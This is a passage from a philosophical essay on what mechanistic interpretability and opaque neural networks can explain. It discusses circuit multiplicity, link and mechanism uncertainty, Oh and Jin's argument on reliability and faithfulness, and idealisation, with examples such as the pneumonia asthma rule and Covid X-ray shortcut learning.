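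In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass such tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations. They also used interventions to test two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be located in the network in 159 ways. When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

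A circuit may work on its own without the network relying on it. Testing a house's two boilers separately can show that each is able to heat the house, but not which one was on last night. Many of the 85 circuits may be alternatives in the same way, and interventions on the complete network could rule some of them out. This reply doesn't apply to the two algorithms, since both passed intervention tests in the complete network.

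Méloux and colleagues cite Potochnik's 2017 book for the view that several explanations can coexist because they have different goals or simplify in different ways. They then deliberately hold the goal and the way of simplifying fixed, which rules out her usual explanation of why scientists have several models of one thing. Physicists can keep both the liquid-drop model and the shell model of the nucleus because they use them for different questions, but here the rival algorithms answer the same question about the same network.

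Potochnik's pluralism can still accommodate some of the results. If the question is which parts of the network could compute XOR on their own, all 85 circuits are correct answers. But if the question is which steps the network goes through, two interpretations that predict different results from an intervention cannot both be right, and calling them both patterns doesn't change that. If no intervention would distinguish them, Potochnik could accept that the network embodies both. Someone who grasped either could then predict how the network responds to any intervention, but could not claim to have found the one algorithm it uses, which many researchers hope to find.

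These networks are tiny, but researchers have found similar results in larger ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour of a language model. Whether this matters depends on how much the circuits differ in what they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the inputs led to circuits that had different parts but were interchangeable in function. People can then ignore the differences and impute to the network only what the circuits share, as a biologist ignores how cheetahs and starfish differ as hunters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven defensible choices in the analysis led to circuits that were not interchangeable. An explanation that depends on such a choice may reflect the analysis as much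 as the network.

The amount of choice may also depend on the prompt. In tests on ordinary-language questions, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Philosophers have begun to work on these problems with researchers in the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers can help to identify assumptions and interpret results, though they have no ready-made answers. One such assumption is that each behaviour has a single explanation. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question, whether evidence must single out one theory. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose judging explanations of networks by their explanatory virtues, the qualities philosophers use to compare scientific theories,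 such as simplicity. These could help to choose among explanations that fit equally well. However, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that we should reject an entirely different account because it involves one more neuron.

Another response is to stop asking which explanation is true. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims only for theories that are right about what we can observe. On this view, researchers can use features to predict and control a network without claiming that the features are its real concepts. That suits someone who only wants to steer the network's outputs. But van Fraassen was concerned with unobservable things like electrons, whereas researchers can inspect and change every neuron.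 If two explanations imply different results inside the network after some change, researchers can often make the change and check what happens.

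## Learning about the world from an opaque model

Researchers could find out exactly how a network predicts diabetes and still not know why people get diabetes. Philosophers therefore distinguish understanding a machine-learning model from understanding a phenomenon with it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, separates the two by what someone is explaining and what she uses to explain it. A developer who explains why the lender's black box rejected an applicant is explaining the model. A doctor who uses a network to explain why some patients develop diabetes is explaining something in the world, and the network is part of her explanation. She would then be using the network as one uses PV = nRT to explain why a heated gas presses harder on its container.

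Physicists can follow the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, but nobody can follow a large neural network. One might conclude that such networks are useful for prediction but not for understanding.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon even if they cannot follow how the model works. In her view, the limit on their understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

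She begins with models whose inner details don't matter. A computer can work out 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by keeping a running product, or by setting up the whole chain and then multiplying back along it. A climate scientist who uses the answer in a model doesn't have to know which method the computer used. Similarly, we learn the same thing from Schelling's model of segregation whether it runs on a computer or someone moves coins around a checkerboard.

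Schelling's model had a different limitation. It showed that mild preferences about neighbours could segregate a city without institutional racism. This is a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about, whereas a how-actually explanation is an account of how it does come about. Limited evidence that people in real cities moved for this reason came only with W. A. V. Clark's studies in the early 1990s. That evidence concerned the link between the model and the city, and added nothing to what was known about how the model worked.

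Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque but differ in how well evidence links them to the world:

- Deep Patient predicts disease from medical records. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 of them for 78 conditions, and it was 15% more accurate than its competitors. One developer said: "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen so many people for it that having had a test says little about who has the disease. This suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
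- A classifier of skin lesions tells melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and its developers said that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is a guide to whether it is cancerous, so link uncertainty is low, at least for white skin, which made up most of the training images.
- Another classifier guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this to support a theory that hormones in the womb affect both faces and orientation. But the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb.

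Sullivan concludes that the skin classifier can help doctors understand why a mole needs a biopsy, but that we can't learn anything from the orientation classifier about the origins of sexual orientation. Deep Patient falls in between. Medical researchers can use it to find correlations to investigate, and if they found out what explained those correlations, doctors could use the network to explain patients' risks. All three networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't explain these differences.

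This is a good argument that link uncertainty matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is irrelevant. Similarly, three equally short-sighted people will read a sign more or less easily depending on the light, but it doesn't follow that short-sightedness has no effect on what they can read.

The comparison with Schelling's model also overstates how much the networks explain. His model includes a possible cause of segregation, the residents' preferences. Sullivan says that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict a range of diseases from medical records, but as Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart point out, this doesn't provide a possible cause of any disease. To get a how-possibly explanation of schizophrenia from Deep Patient, a doctor would have to know which features of the records the network relies on.

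### How much of the network people need to understand

Räz and Beisbart defend the more common view that our poor understanding of networks limits what we can understand with them. They begin with the comparison to multiplication. We can define a factorial in one line, so we know what the computer is calculating even if we don't know how. Nobody can write such a definition for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Even with pictures of only 28 by 28 black or white pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10²³⁶. A standard collection gives the right answer for 70,000 of them. For the rest, we have no description of what the network calculates other than the network itself.

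Sullivan accepts that people need some idea of which features a network uses, but she thinks they can get enough from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Räz and Beisbart answer that each map covers one image and small changes to it. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some widely used methods produce similar maps before and after researchers scramble the network's weights, so those maps can't show what the network learnt.

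Their main argument is that a network can predict well for the wrong reasons. One of their examples, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, a readable list of rules, had learnt that patients with asthma were at lower risk. That was true of the records, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients, because it might have learnt the same rule, or others like it, without anyone being able to see them.

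Sullivan could call this link uncertainty, since the trouble is how the rule relates to the disease. But people noticed the trouble by reading the model. Räz and Beisbart conclude that the two problems can't be separated, because finding out which features a network uses is often how people find out what links it to the world. They seem right. Clark could test Schelling's model by asking people about their preferences because he knew the model was about preferences, whereas a doctor with only Deep Patient's predictions would not know what to test. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, report a similar argument by Srećković and colleagues that scientists cannot design experiments to look for causes while the correlations a network uses remain hidden.

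Räz and Beisbart ask for more than this example supports when they turn to the theory of deep learning. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on training images and found that networks could still memorise them. The same networks do well on new images when trained on correct labels, which is puzzling because they could have just memorised the training images. Räz and Beisbart think that without a solution to this puzzle we can't know whether a network is right for the right reasons. A general theory would help, but the researchers who found the asthma rule didn't need one, and Räz and Beisbart allow that people might understand why a particular network succeeds without one.

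So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both think people can ignore most of a network's weights but must know something about the features it uses. Räz and Beisbart agree that networks can add to objectual understanding, for example by revealing correlations that doctors had not noticed, but they deny that this amounts to understanding why anyone falls ill.

### Two kinds of opacity

Florian Boge's account helps explain why knowing how a network works may not be enough. He distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how training changes the network in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learnt from the data. Computer simulations are also often too complicated to follow, so how-opacity is not new, but Boge thinks what-opacity is special to deep learning.

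The difference comes from how people build the two kinds of model. Each constant in the van der Waals equation represents a property of molecules, so a physicist can lower the constant *a* to find out what would happen if molecules attracted one another less. Someone who writes a simulation also begins with ideas about the thing she is simulating. The developer of a network begins with ideas about the data, such as which photographs show melanoma, and training then sets the weights. The inputs and outputs mean something to her in advance, but the weights do not. Researchers can sometimes work out later what parts of a network respond to, by tracing circuits, for example. Boge regards the result as a new model that people have made, rather than one that was already in the network.

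Neuroscience is a partial exception. Buijsman and Durán explain that scientists can take a network's units to represent nerve cells and its weights the strength of the connections between them. The network is then an idealised model of a brain in much the usual sense, although real nerve cells are far more complicated and brains probably learn differently.

Elsewhere, Boge expects discoveries that scientists struggle to explain. In one of his examples, a network trained on the text of scientific papers predicted which materials would turn heat into electricity. When researchers used only papers from before a certain date, about 20% to 45% of its top 50 predictions were materials that scientists later discovered. A chemist would find such a list useful, but she would not learn from it what the materials had in common.

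Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that this kind of ignorance deserves its own name. Jensen calls it mechanism uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the causes behind the dependencies that a network has found. On this view, networks resemble phenomenological models, which fit observations without explaining them, more than they resemble Schelling's checkerboard. The Rydberg formula is a standard example of a phenomenological model. It gives the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen emits:

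1/λ = R(1/n² − 1/m²)

Here R is a constant, and n and m are whole numbers with m larger than n. For n = 2 and m = 3, the wavelength is about 656 nanometres, which is hydrogen's red line. From the 1880s, physicists could make accurate predictions with the formula, but they could not explain why it worked until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913.

Jensen's term fits the asthma rule better than Sullivan's does. The rule was closely linked to the data, since asthmatic patients had died less often, but nobody could tell from the rule why. Schelling, by contrast, knew the mechanism in his model exactly but not whether it operated in any real city.

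### A reliable model and a faithful explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better networks and better explanations of them would not together remove the problem. Even if a network tracked a disease perfectly and an explanation described the network perfectly, they argue, the explanation would not describe the disease.

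Oh and Jin write f for the phenomenon, h for the network that predicts it and g for an explanation of the network, so that g approximates h and h approximates f. To check that h is reliable, researchers compare its predictions with what happens. To check that g is faithful, they compare it with h. Neither check tests whether h arrives at an outcome the way f does, which a scientist needs to know to explain the phenomenon. Oh and Jin support this with three cases in which the network agrees more and more closely with the world.

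In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that radiographers use to show left and right. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers were a clue to the source. On X-rays from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps correctly showed what the networks relied on, but recognising that the markers were not signs of disease required knowledge of X-rays.

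Suppose that the misleading feature is present everywhere researchers can look. Patients with the disease might always lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease would then make the same predictions in every hospital, so further testing on ordinary patients could not tell them apart. One sick patient lying as healthy patients do would be enough to distinguish them, but no such patient turns up. Researchers could alter an image to show disease in a body positioned like a healthy one, or find a ward where everybody lies in the same position. Either way, they would be relying on something they already knew about the disease or the ward.

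In the last case, the network is right about every possible input and uses no misleading feature, but this is still not enough. Suppose a plant grows 1 centimetre in its first week, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and so on. One model predicts its height after n weeks by adding up each week's growth, and another by calculating n(n + 1)/2. Both predict 55 centimetres after ten weeks, and they agree for every other n. A perfectly faithful explanation of the second model would describe it as multiplying and then halving, but nothing in the plant does that.

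A scientist who happened to have the adding model would have a true account of how the plant grows, but only by luck, because everything she had checked would be equally true of the other model. Her luck would be like that of Pritchard's man who learns the real cause of a fire from a partygoer dressed as a fireman.

Oh and Jin consider the reply that developers could build the right causes into a network, for example by blanking out everything but the lungs so that the network can't use the markers. That may well help, but the developers would be supplying part of the explanation from what they know about X-rays, not learning it from the network. The network could also still process the image of the lungs in a way unrelated to how the disease damages them.

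The argument holds, but the gap it identifies also arises with models other than networks. Newton showed in 1687 that a gas would obey Boyle's law if it consisted of particles at rest that pushed their neighbours away with a force inversely proportional to distance. He left open whether real gases consist of such particles. The moving molecules of the kinetic theory also produce Boyle's law, so physicists could not tell which account was right by measuring pressure and volume. They came to accept moving molecules because the kinetic theory also explained other things, such as how gases mix and why a gas's viscosity hardly depends on its density. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that machine learning makes such problems common. Scientists most often use it on complicated data, where many incompatible mechanisms fit the observations about equally well, so accurate prediction is weak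 evidence that anyone has found the right mechanism.

The neural network AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein folds into, but not by following the steps the protein takes to get there. Buijsman and Durán quote biologists who say that it succeeded because scientists' library of single-domain protein structures was nearly complete. It could correctly predict the fold of a single chain of haemoglobin, although in nature that chain never takes this shape without the iron-containing molecule it binds. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also handles molecules that bind to proteins.

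Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable network and a faithful explanation of it can never establish a how-actually explanation on their own. The two can suggest a how-possibly explanation or contribute to objectual understanding, but even this requires outside support. That support could come from an independent theory of the phenomenon, similar systems that scientists already understand, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Without it, nobody could tell a promising hypothesis about the disease from a quirk of the training data.

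Experiments are closer to reliability tests than this suggests. Suppose a gardener stops the plant growing in its third week, and it then carries on as before. The adding model has a step for that week, so she can leave the step out and predict 52 centimetres. The other model has no such step. If she then measures the plant to see whether it is 52 centimetres tall, she is checking a prediction against an outcome, as in any test of reliability. So better tests of reliability can tell her about mechanisms, provided that they include plants whose growth she has changed, not just more plants left alone. Oh and Jin are right that she must know something about plants to choose a useful change.

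### Simplifications that nobody chose

Another objection to Sullivan's comparison of networks with idealised models is that a network's simplifications result from training, and its developers may not know what they are. A physicist who ignores the forces between molecules, by contrast, chooses to do so and knows roughly when this will cause trouble. Sullivan acknowledges in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that machine-learning models are driven by data, not by theories or hypotheses. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) similarly argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that people build these models with little regard for the theories of the science concerned.

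In 2018, for example, Stephan Rasp and colleagues trained a network to stand in for a detailed but slow simulation of clouds. It was accurate until sea temperatures rose more than 4 degrees, beyond the range of its training data. Buijsman and Durán report Suzanne Kawamleh's diagnosis that the network failed because it did not represent the physical process by which warm air rises. The climate researchers could guess that their network might fail outside its training range. But unlike a physicist using PV = nRT, they didn't know what their model left out, so they had no comparable way to tell how it would fail or to find weak points within that range.

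The objection, though, combines choosing a simplification with knowing what it leaves out, and only the knowledge matters. Whether anyone chose a simplification makes little difference to how good it is. The developers of the orientation classifier chose to treat sexual orientation as fixed and binary, and Sullivan counts this among the reasons their network explains so little. If a computer program had output PV = nRT with no reference to forces between molecules, and the physicist had then discovered that the equation worked only for thin gases and why, she would understand gases as well as if she had made the assumption herself.

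On Elgin's account, a falsehood can contribute to understanding even if it isn't deliberate. Copernicus sincerely believed that the earth moved in a circle, and Elgin still credits him with some understanding of its motion. But her account of models requires that people can tell what a model displays. A paint card in a sealed envelope may be exactly the right green, but no customer can use it to choose a paint. If nobody knows which features a network relies on, a doctor cannot impute them to the disease. The doctor also cannot accept the network's simplifications in Elgin's sense, because acceptance is a policy about which inferences to draw from a claim, and she doesn't know what the claims are. It may be reasonable for her to adopt a policy of trusting the skin classifier on photographs like those in its training set, but this doesn't help her understand why a mole is dangerous.

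Potochnik treats idealisations as assumptions. Nobody assumes what a network has learnt, so its simplifications might not strictly count as idealisations. But her conditions for understanding don't depend on where a falsehood came from. One of them is knowing roughly where a causal pattern holds, which is hard with an opaque network.

The asthma rule shows that people can sometimes meet this requirement afterwards. Nobody chose the falsehood that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and at first nobody recognised it. Once doctors had seen the rule and knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients, they could replace it with the causal pattern that early intensive care helps such patients survive. They could also say that the original rule would fail in any hospital that relied on it to send asthmatic patients home.
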